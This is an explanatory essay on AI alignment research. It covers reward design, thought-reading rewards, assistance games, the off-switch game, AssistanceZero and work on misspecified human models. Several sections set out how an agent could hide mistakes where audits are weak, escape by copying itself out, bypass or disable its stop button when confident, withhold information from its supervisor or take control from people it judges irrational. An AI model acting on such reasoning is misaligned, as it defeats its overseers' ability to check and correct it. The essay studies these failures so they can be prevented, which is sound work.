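A commenter on the essay questioned whether people settle new cases this way. Through most of history, people who lived alongside slaves had little objection to slavery, and later moral progress owed much to culture and argument, which an AI can learn too. The commenter also said that Claude already reasons sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes had anticipated this last point in a footnote, arguing that such cases aren't truly unfamiliar to a language model because its training text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. That reply has some force for language models, but a brain-like agent that learned about people from scratch wouldn't have that background, so the cases would be unfamiliar to it.

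In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes writes that both options feel unacceptable and that he kept rejecting plans because they had one flaw or the other. He now leans toward letting the updates continue, partly because people already live that way and partly because an agent with foresight could protect the values that matter to it. Programmers who take this approach need a reward function whose mistakes they can tolerate for years.

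### Does the proposal survive an agent that foresees it?

The deduction of 50 for a hidden breakage deters hiding only where audits catch more than 10 percent of cases, because the agent loses 5 when the sensor records a broken item. If a robot sweeps the pieces under a shelf and the audit catches 90 percent of such cases, the agent loses 45 on average, so it does better to leave the pieces in view of the sensor. But suppose aisle 9 has no camera and audits there catch only 2 percent. The agent then loses an average of 1 by hiding a breakage there. A critic that can distinguish the aisles will learn to assign a higher value to leaving the pieces in view everywhere except aisle 9, and the deduction would have to exceed 250 to change that.

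*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) generalizes from cases like this one. Byrnes calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying. The reward always reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" but only usually reinforces "follow the rules", so he expects the agent to learn the former. The agent would generalize from small undetected cheats to larger ones, until it would gladly smuggle out a copy of itself if it were sure of success. The copy could buy computers, hire people or put pressure on the staff, which would help with almost any goal the reward had taught. His claim is about what the agent would want, whether or not it ever gets the chance to act on it.

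One hopeful reply is that programmers can stage fake opportunities to cheat and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes compares this with a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, so nobody would expect him to stay in his cell if a riot left the guards dead and the front door open.

Another reply is that honesty is the simpler rule and simple rules are easier to learn. Byrnes answers that today's systems already learn exceptions to rules when doing so increases reward. For example, MuZero could learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue. Byrnes is also not much reassured by the good behavior of language models trained on human feedback, because that training is a weak form of reinforcement learning. Models trained by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers have often lied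 and cheated.

A commenter made a stronger objection: oversight only has to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit it, and AI assistants could help with the checking. The commenter complained that the essay treats the hostile AI as flawless and the helpful ones as badly flawed. The warehouse example supports the objection. With a deduction of 50, hiding a breakage benefits the agent only where the chance of detection is below 10 percent, so the overseers have to keep it above 10 percent in every situation the agent can tell apart. Byrnes rewrote part of the essay in response and granted that assistants might keep an equally capable agent from drifting too far. He still expects some cheats to get through and leave the agent wanting more. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether overseers can find blind spots like aisle 9 before the agent does, which is harder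 with a more capable agent because it can tell more situations apart.

Another commenter proposed that the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and score plans pessimistically, for instance by subtracting five standard deviations from its best guess. If a familiar plan scores 20 with a standard deviation of 1, it counts as 15. A strange plan that scores 60 with a standard deviation of 10 counts as only 10, so the agent would have to investigate cautiously before trying it. This could prevent many bizarre exploits without ruling out invention. It would help less with aisle 9, where the reward function has data from hundreds of quiet days and its estimated uncertainty would be low.

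### Rewards that read the agent's thoughts

Byrnes instead favors a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking. In his thought experiment, a supernatural being offers a person a button that would destroy a planet of happy aliens whom nobody on Earth could ever meet, and would get the person's spouse a small bubble tea. No one would ever know, yet nearly everyone would refuse. On his account, just thinking about the aliens' suffering triggers a negative reward, as real and immediate as the one from a stubbed toe.

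Evolution had to build this reward without access to learned concepts. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brainstem has crude innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person. When these detectors fire, they train a learned predictor to recognize the brain activity involved in thinking about a person. When nobody is around, the training stops but the predictor keeps running, so it can also respond to thoughts of people who are far away or imaginary. The reward function uses the predictor's output. Fear of spiders works similarly, since a person who closes their eyes still knows the spider is there and still feels afraid.

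In the warehouse, programmers could train a classifier to recognize when the agent is thinking about deceiving the supervisor and deduct reward whenever it does. If the deduction were 8, the agent would lose an average of 9 by hiding a breakage in aisle 9 (8 for the thought and 1 for the risk of an audit) and 5 by leaving the pieces in view, so its choice would no longer depend on the camera.

Bill Hibbard suggested an early version of the idea in 2012, in which reward functions take the agent's beliefs as input instead of its observations. Everitt and colleagues test this in another version of their grid, where the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over part of its camera lens. A reward based on the camera counts the pictures as diamonds. But the agent needs an accurate idea of where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see later, so a reward based on its beliefs can count only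 the real ones. Likewise, a warehouse agent that sends empty boxes past the scanner knows they are empty, so a reward based on its beliefs can exclude them. This requires code that reads the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can gain reward by getting into belief states that the code misreads.

Rewarding an agent based on its thoughts doesn't guarantee good behavior. Curiosity is also rewarded this way, and Byrnes thinks it makes alignment harder. A commenter on the scheming essay pointed out that his argument also applies to any imperfect thought reader, since an agent can get away with a lie by fooling the classifier, just as it can by fooling the supervisor. Byrnes partly agreed. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he suggested that human compassion lasts because its updates stop when no one else is present, so people don't gradually unlearn it while alone. He partly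 withdrew this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He now thinks that stopping updates by itself produces phobias and caution, and that people are kind to the distant aliens because the reward is attached to the right belief, that the aliens are happy.

The programmers also have to decide whether to keep retraining the classifier as the agent learns. If they retrain it on the supervisor's judgments, every successful lie adds a wrong label to its training data. If they freeze it, the agent's concepts may shift until the classifier no longer recognizes deception. Byrnes tentatively prefers to find the relevant concepts with interpretability tools, but says he needs to think more about this problem.

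## Setting up an assistance game

The warehouse programmers could build an agent that tries to learn what the supervisor wants, instead of specifying it themselves. The older plan was to infer a reward function from human behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and have an agent maximize it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) describes two flaws in this plan. First, an agent that watched people in the morning would infer that coffee is rewarding and would then try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person is working efficiently and alone, but someone teaching an agent to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are. An assistance game therefore treats the human as a second player.

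### Two players and one reward

At each step both players see the state s. The human takes an action a_H, the agent takes an action a_R, and the payoff to both is the same number:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, but the agent has only a probability distribution over θ and never sees the payoffs. Both players try to maximize the expected sum of payoffs, discounted by γ as before.

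In the warehouse, θ might run from 0, if the supervisor cares only about careful packing, to 1, if only speed matters. When the supervisor repacks a box or lets a half-checked truck leave, the agent updates its estimate of θ. Its goal, to perform well according to the true θ, stays the same. This solves the coffee problem, because the agent's goal is for the human to have coffee.

Cooperative games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve. Each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen, and general methods take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because only θ is private. It can be treated as a problem for a coordinator who sees what both players see, but not θ, and gives the supervisor a rule: "If you care most about speed, wave the truck through; otherwise repack the box." The supervisor applies the rule, and the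 coordinator learns something about θ from the supervisor's action. This turns the game into a single-agent partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. If the warehouse has 1,000 possible states and θ has 50 possible values, the POMDP has 50,000 states, however long the players have been working.

The best pair of policies therefore needs only the current state and the agent's belief about θ. Once the agent has updated its belief, it can forget which boxes the supervisor repacked. But POMDPs are still hard to solve, and nobody can program a supervisor to follow a coordinator's rules. In practice, developers choose a model of how the human behaves and compute the agent's best response to it, so the agent can draw wrong conclusions if the model is wrong.

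### Why teaching beats silent demonstration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot, which starts with no idea of the human's preferences, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ was somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's output. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot takes this into account when it infers θ from what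 the human makes.

Because the two players share a payoff, one teaches and the other learns without being told to. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to be instructive than from expert ones. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while the instructive one visited both good areas.

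*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a toy building task to show that a robot that doesn't expect teaching can become impossible to correct. Two blocks remain. One possible shape needs both at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 80 percent sure of the second. The human puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human is just building treats this move as certain if the human wants the first shape and as having an even chance if the human wants the second. Its probability for the first shape therefore rises only from 20 to 33 percent, and it puts its own block on top. If the human had started with a block on top, the robot would have become even surer of the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move by the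 human can stop it from completing that shape.

A robot that expects the human to teach it reasons that someone who wanted a block on top would have put one there, because that move leaves no doubt. It concludes that a block at the side means the other shape, so it builds the right shape whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning solves the game exactly if the players are perfectly rational, every goal has its own signal, and signaling doesn't lower the human's reward.

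*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks learning to play an assistance game developed ways to seek information and answer questions.

### The off-switch game

An agent that expects to learn from the supervisor also has a reason to leave its stop button working. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyze a robot with three options. It can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows the plan's value U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

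Suppose the warehouse agent is considering packing goods loosely so that the trucks leave an hour early. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the supervisor caring mostly about speed, in which case the plan is worth +10. Otherwise the supervisor cares mostly about breakages, and the plan is worth −20.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
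| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

A rational supervisor allows the plan only if U is positive, so waiting keeps the possible gain and removes the possible loss. Compared with switching off, waiting adds the expected gains, 0.6 × 10 = 6. Compared with acting, it avoids the expected losses, 0.4 × 20 = 8. The agent's incentive to wait is its advantage over the better alternative, and is therefore the smaller of the two:

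Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] } = min{6, 8} = 6

Neither term can be negative, so an agent facing a rational human never does better by disabling the button, and it does strictly worse if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This is an instance of the standard decision theory result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

The result depends on the agent treating the supervisor's choice as evidence. If the agent thought the supervisor pressed the button at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the agent would rather switch itself off. Uncertainty about reward isn't enough by itself, because an agent that can't learn anything more might as well plan with the average reward. Utility indifference is more modest because it gives the agent no positive reason to keep the button working.

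As the agent becomes more confident, its incentive to wait shrinks. If it is 95 percent sure that the supervisor wants speed, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5. At 99 percent, the values are 9.7 and 9.9. If waiting cost 0.5 in delays, the agent would stop waiting once it was more than 97.5 percent sure. A completely certain agent gains nothing by waiting, so any chance that the supervisor will make a mistake gives it a reason to bypass the button.

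Programmers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what the supervisor wants can't tell which plan is worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

They acknowledge another limitation, which is that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. If the warehouse agent could learn the supervisor's priorities from old emails, it could disable the button, read the emails and then decide. That plan would also be worth 6. A brain-like agent with a good world model would have many such sources of information.

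### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Most earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer. The assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both players receive +1 for every correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for every incorrect one. Supplies are unlimited, so the assistant can't help just by fetching blocks.

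Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a policy without planning. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the human's moves, so the clearest signal was that placing blocks lowered the reward. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, along with other changes, raised the share of the house it built to 7 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

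AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, with a neural network that reads the history of play and produces four outputs:

- the assistant's likely good moves;
- the total reward to expect from here on;
- the probability of each block type at each location in the blueprint;
- the human's probable next move.

A tree search then uses these outputs to look ahead. It picks a promising move for the assistant, samples a human reply from the predictions, works out the resulting state and repeats the process. It can't look up the reward for a step without the blueprint, so it averages over the possible blueprints:

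estimated reward = Σ over θ of P(θ | history) × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

If the network gives a 70 percent chance that an empty location should hold stone, placing stone there scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 on average. At 40 percent the average score would be −0.2, so the assistant should wait for more evidence. When the search reaches a new position, it adds the network's estimate of future reward and passes the total back up the tree. The assistant chooses the moves that the search explores most.

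During training, the simulator supplied the correct answers. The network learned to predict the real blueprint, the simulated human's moves and the rewards that followed, and to choose the moves that the search preferred. An extra penalty kept its guesses from drifting toward the houses it had seen most recently. A simulated human needed 200 building actions alone but only 158 with AssistanceZero, which built 27 percent of the house. AssistanceZero did equally well with the search turned off after training, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation during play.

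The other baselines imitated the usual training of language models. A pretrained assistant learned to predict human moves from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprint removed, much as a coding assistant learns to complete code. A fine-tuned version then learned to copy an expert human helper. The researchers tested all three assistants with a more capable simulated builder:

| Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Share built by assistant |
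|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison somewhat favors AssistanceZero, because the fine-tuned assistant had recordings of only nine sessions with the expert helper, while AssistanceZero could practice in a simulator that included every blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test RLHF, because a rater can't easily tell whether a single step to the left was helpful.

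In a study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

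AssistanceZero is already roughly the kind of model-based learner discussed here. It has a planner, a learned value estimate and a learned model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compare it to MuZero. The game supplied the rules for how blocks behave, but a brain-like agent would also have to learn their equivalent.

### What an efficient learner can guarantee

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how well a human and an assistant can do when they must learn to understand each other as they go. The human and assistant play T rounds. In each round, the human has a wish and takes an action, and the assistant responds after seeing only that action. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. In the 2016 game, the agent doesn't see the rewards, so this version is easier in that respect.

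Suppose the supervisor has 20 unlabeled buttons and the agent has 200 routines. The best they could do is agree on the most useful code, with one routine for each button. *Assistance regret* measures how far they fall short of a chosen fraction α of what that code would have earned:

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies, in hindsight) − (reward earned)

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring factors that depend on the number of actions, it averages about 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the best code would earn 0.9 per round, the algorithms guarantee the players about 0.57 per round in the long run. If the players agree beforehand on a way to announce changes of policy, regret grows only as √T. In both cases, the supervisor has to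 follow the human's half of the algorithm.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, meaning that fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists widely believe that they don't. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem. Each routine satisfies some of the supervisor's possible wishes, and the task is to choose, from more than 10²⁷ possible sets, the 20 routines that together satisfy the most. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. An assistant that learned efficiently and had a better guarantee would provide a fast randomized algorithm for this NP-hard problem, which would imply RP = NP.

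This limit concerns the worst case, and its proof relies on a shortage of signals. A supervisor who can type sentences has plenty of signals, and in the block-building game each shape has its own, so the players lose nothing. For a long-running agent, the more worrying restriction is that the wishes must not depend on how the players behave. If an adversary can choose each wish in response to earlier play, there are games with five buttons in which any learning algorithm falls short of the best code by at least a third of a point per round, however long the game runs. Supervisors aren't adversaries, but an assistant's actions can change what people want.

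### Where the objective would go in a brain-like agent

An assistance objective consists of a belief about θ and a rule for ranking plans by how well they would serve θ, neither of which is a reward function. AlphaZero's reward function gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that swapping the two signs would produce an expert at losing. That reward function works because a program can check who won, whereas no sensor in the warehouse detects θ.

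The belief would go in the world model. A capable agent would probably form one anyway, since knowing what the supervisor wants helps to predict what the supervisor will do. But an agent could also use that knowledge to deceive the supervisor, so whether it helps depends on the ranking rule. That rule fits naturally in the planner, which could average over possible values of θ as AssistanceZero does. Developers can't easily do this in a language model, because they train its behavior and don't choose how it reasons. They could do it in a brain-like agent, but they would still have to find the supervisor's choices and wishes among the world model's unlabeled concepts. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues had both in a form their code could read.

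The programmers might prefer to turn the belief into a reward. A separate module could estimate θ from the supervisor's messages, and the reward function could score outcomes using the latest estimate. The agent would then have a reason to influence the estimate. With a 0.6 probability that the supervisor wants speed, loose packing scores −2. If the agent holds up orders all morning until the supervisor types "hurry up", the module might raise the probability to 0.9, and the same loose packing would score 7. An agent that instead ranks plans by its own belief knows that it caused the hurry, so it learns little from the message about what the supervisor originally wanted.

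Putting the objective in the planner avoids that incentive but leaves the critic with nothing reliable to learn from. AssistanceZero's value estimates were accurate because the simulator had the blueprint and scored every block. In a real warehouse, the critic would have to learn from the agent's estimates of how well it was serving the supervisor, and any mistake in how the agent interprets people would carry over into its values.

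## Assistance games when the model of the human is learned

When the supervisor repacks a box, an assistance-game agent can update its belief about θ only if it has a *behavioral model*, a rule for predicting how a person with each possible θ would act. In the off-switch game, the rule was that the human always chooses correctly. AssistanceZero learned its rule from simulated humans whose blueprints the simulator supplied. A brain-like agent in a real warehouse would have to infer from the same behavior both what the supervisor wants and how well the supervisor pursues it.

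### Prediction can't separate goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The agent observes the behavior, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. It can't do this even if it knows what the person would do in every situation, because for any reward function, some planner produces the same behavior.

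Suppose the supervisor repacks damaged boxes and waves the rest through. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- The supervisor wants intact parcels and is fairly good at getting them.
- The supervisor wants broken parcels and is systematically bad at getting them.
- The supervisor wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- The supervisor wants, in each situation, to do exactly what the supervisor in fact does.

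The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the pair, and find that this doesn't help. Reversing the sign of both the goal and the planner barely lengthens the program, so the lover of broken parcels is about as simple as the lover of intact ones. The reflex explanation needs little more than a description of the behavior, which every explanation has to include. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and call this a conjecture.

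A world model that learns by predicting gets the same score for all four explanations, so more observation won't help the agent choose among them. People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about likely goals and reasonable behavior that they didn't get from observation alone. For example, they might assume that someone who swears after dropping a box didn't mean to drop it. Programmers would have to build some of these assumptions into the agent. Human-like innate drives might supply a few, but nobody has shown that they would.

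Looking inside the person's brain could also help. Suppose Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob and think from his manner that he will win. Her call is the same either way, but an observer who could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner could tell which motive she had. The observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards, which is the same labeling problem that programmers face with the agent's own world model.

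### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Most researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliable they are. If β is 1 and two options differ in value by 2, a person picks the better one 88 percent of the time. This model treats mistakes as random. If a supervisor always underestimates how long reloading takes, an agent that uses the model may conclude that the supervisor wants the trucks to be late.

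*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this assumption in random decision problems and a simulated driving task. Treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational made the inferred goals much less accurate. In many cases, an agent that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength did far better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. When actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the behavioral model can push the squared error in the inferred reward above half its maximum. But the proof needs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the record, which would be a strange coincidence. The encouraging result assumes log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes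 someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. It gives

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the model and the person's real behavior, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the bound.

The researchers also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The inferred goal became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play toward the way these people actually played. The goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad, so the experiment shows little about goals as complicated as a supervisor's.

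Even the encouraging bound weakens for people with long-term aims. If the model has the person's discount factor wrong, the bound on D grows in proportion to |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)). This expression equals 10 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, and 100 for 0.99 and 0.995, even though the second error is ten times smaller.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic about errors of this kind. Suppose the supervisor's reward function gives +900 for every hour that ends with tidy shelves and −1,000 for every hour that begins with them. If the supervisor discounts by 0.9 per hour, the next hour's penalty is worth −900 now, so the two terms cancel and don't affect behavior. An agent that assumes a discount of 0.91 values the penalty at −910, so it calculates that the two terms would make every tidy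 hour worth −10. Since it sees no sign that the supervisor avoids tidiness, it infers a reward function without those terms. At 0.91, the inferred function disagrees with the true one about tidy shelves, and larger canceling terms would make the disagreement arbitrarily large.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can cause a reward error of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in opposite order. Small errors about how actions affect the world can be just as harmful, but errors in β are harmless. Skalse and Abate also object to the way Hong and colleagues measure reward error, because it treats a reward function and its exact opposite as close together if their values are small.

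These are worst cases, and few supervisors have goals with huge entries that cancel out. Programmers could exclude such reward functions, but they would have to be sure they weren't excluding the true one. So a slightly wrong model may often work well, but it isn't guaranteed to. Learning the behavioral model from data should make it more accurate, though Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it unrealistic to expect an error-free model except in very narrow domains.

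### A stop button and a supervisor who makes mistakes

In the off-switch example, packing loosely is worth +10 if the supervisor mostly wants speed and −20 otherwise. Now suppose the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability e, either stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one. If the agent thinks the plan is good with probability p, then

value of waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e

| p | Best alternative to waiting | Value of waiting | Agent waits if e is below |
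|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Switch itself off, 0 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | Act at once, 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | Act at once, 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

With a supervisor who errs 5 percent of the time, the agent waits if it thinks the plan has a 0.9 probability of being good, but not if it thinks the probability is 0.99. The same calculation determines whether it obeys if someone presses the button anyway. A press lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.32, so the agent stops. If the agent started at 0.99, the probability falls only to 0.84 and the plan's expected value is still about 5, which gives the agent a reason to continue.

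An assistance-game agent becomes confident by learning from the supervisor. Once it has learned all it can, it learns almost nothing new from a button press and no longer has a reason to defer. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The problem does no harm if the agent has learned the right goal. But suppose θ covers only speed and careful packing, while the supervisor also worries about noise at night. The agent will still settle on the best-fitting value of θ, and it may become very sure of that value because it compares only the possibilities in its model.

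*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programming error has this effect. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In one, the human's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true reward is 2 − 52θ for a risky action and 1 for a safe one. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error makes the agent calculate 2 + 52θ for the risky action. When θ is 1, the faulty agent calculates a reward of 54, ignores the human's orders and gets −50. This happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the average reward by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

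Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey, because its faulty calculation favors disobeying. If programmers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe action and shut down any agent that does something else, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. But if the faulty agent finds a route that avoids the button, the average becomes negative again.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes the agent has drawn the right conclusions about θ from the evidence. Carey argues that people most need a stop button when something in the agent has gone wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the code is faulty, along with an agent that has no incentive to remove it.

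#### The replies from Russell's side

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, helped develop assistance games. In 2017 Smitha Milli, Russell and two colleagues argued that a robot that serves people well shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. On this view, an agent that is justifiably 99 percent sure of a decision does better by overruling a supervisor who errs 5 percent of the time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one over whether overruling the supervisor is a feature or a bug. It's a feature only if the agent's confidence is justified, which the supervisor may be unable to check.

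Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard against wrong models. The agent obeys every order for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts the orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. Carey replies that some errors would pass this test. Suppose the warehouse agent's model treats "stop the robots" and "pause the robots for a minute" as the same order. The agent predicts every order correctly during the trial, but afterward, when the supervisor wants the robots stopped, it pauses them for a minute.

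Another option is to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter, so that the true goal is always among those it considers possible. Carey considers the resulting calculation intractable, and any shortcuts would themselves have to be free of serious mistakes. *Human Control* (2023) concluded that no algorithm yet gave a system an incentive to accept corrections across plausible toy examples. The later guarantee from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac applies only when the human is perfectly rational.

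### When the agent and the supervisor see different things

An assistant can have a reason to bypass even a human who never makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human who wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a utility of 0.

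| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the highest possible, so the best assistant bypasses its off switch half the time.

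This incentive disappears if the human already knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass it all on. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which partial measures, such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange short messages, make the assistant defer less often. A brain-like agent's knowledge is spread across a huge unlabeled world model, so in practice it could pass on only a summary.

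An assistant can also gain by limiting what the human sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) define interference as choosing an action that gives the human less information than another action whose other effects are the same. They find three reasons why an assistant that fully shares the human's goals might do this.

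One reason for an agent to hide information is to send a signal. If the agent can't speak, it might turn off the camera on a loading dock to show that the dock is unsafe. A supervisor who knows this code learns more from the blank screen than from the picture, so the agent's policy as a whole hides nothing useful. Another reason is to learn what the supervisor wants. The agent might hide the carriers' prices so that the supervisor's choice shows how much speed matters. This second incentive goes away if the supervisor can tell the agent how much speed matters.

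The remaining reason for an agent to withhold information is to prevent the supervisor's mistakes, and this reason may still apply when the two can talk. Suppose the supervisor is noisily rational with β = 1 and knows only that carrier A is better than carrier B by 4 on average. The supervisor picks A 98 percent of the time, for an average gain of 3.93. The agent knows whether the true difference is 1 or 7. If it tells the supervisor, the supervisor picks A only 73 percent of the time when the difference is 1, and the average gain falls to 3.86. An agent that wants the best outcome for the supervisor would therefore withhold the true difference.

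Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy and how it changes can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though less certain ones. Few supervisors could track the policy of an agent that learns from everything it sees.

### When the agent can change what the supervisor wants

Assistance games treat θ as fixed, but people change their minds, and an agent that talks to them every day influences those changes. Suppose the warehouse agent begins each morning report with the previous day's fastest truck. After six months the supervisor sincerely cares more about speed, so loose packing, which used to score badly, now scores well. The agent has not misjudged the supervisor. If it serves whatever the supervisor wants at the time, it gains by encouraging goals that are easy to satisfy, but if it serves only the original goal, it ignores every later change of mind, including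 the well-considered ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann tried to define mathematically what it means for an agent to override a person's goals. In their definition, the agent does this when it puts the person in a situation where the person's behavior serves those goals badly. The definition has no natural zero point, so failing to turn someone into a perfect decision-maker also counts as overriding. It also shows why an agent has an incentive to take control. If the supervisor's own decisions achieve 90 out of a possible 100 by the supervisor's standards, an agent that can control those decisions gains 10 by doing so. They call this the darker side of the argument against blind obedience, because the ideal servant would "take control away from an irrational human."

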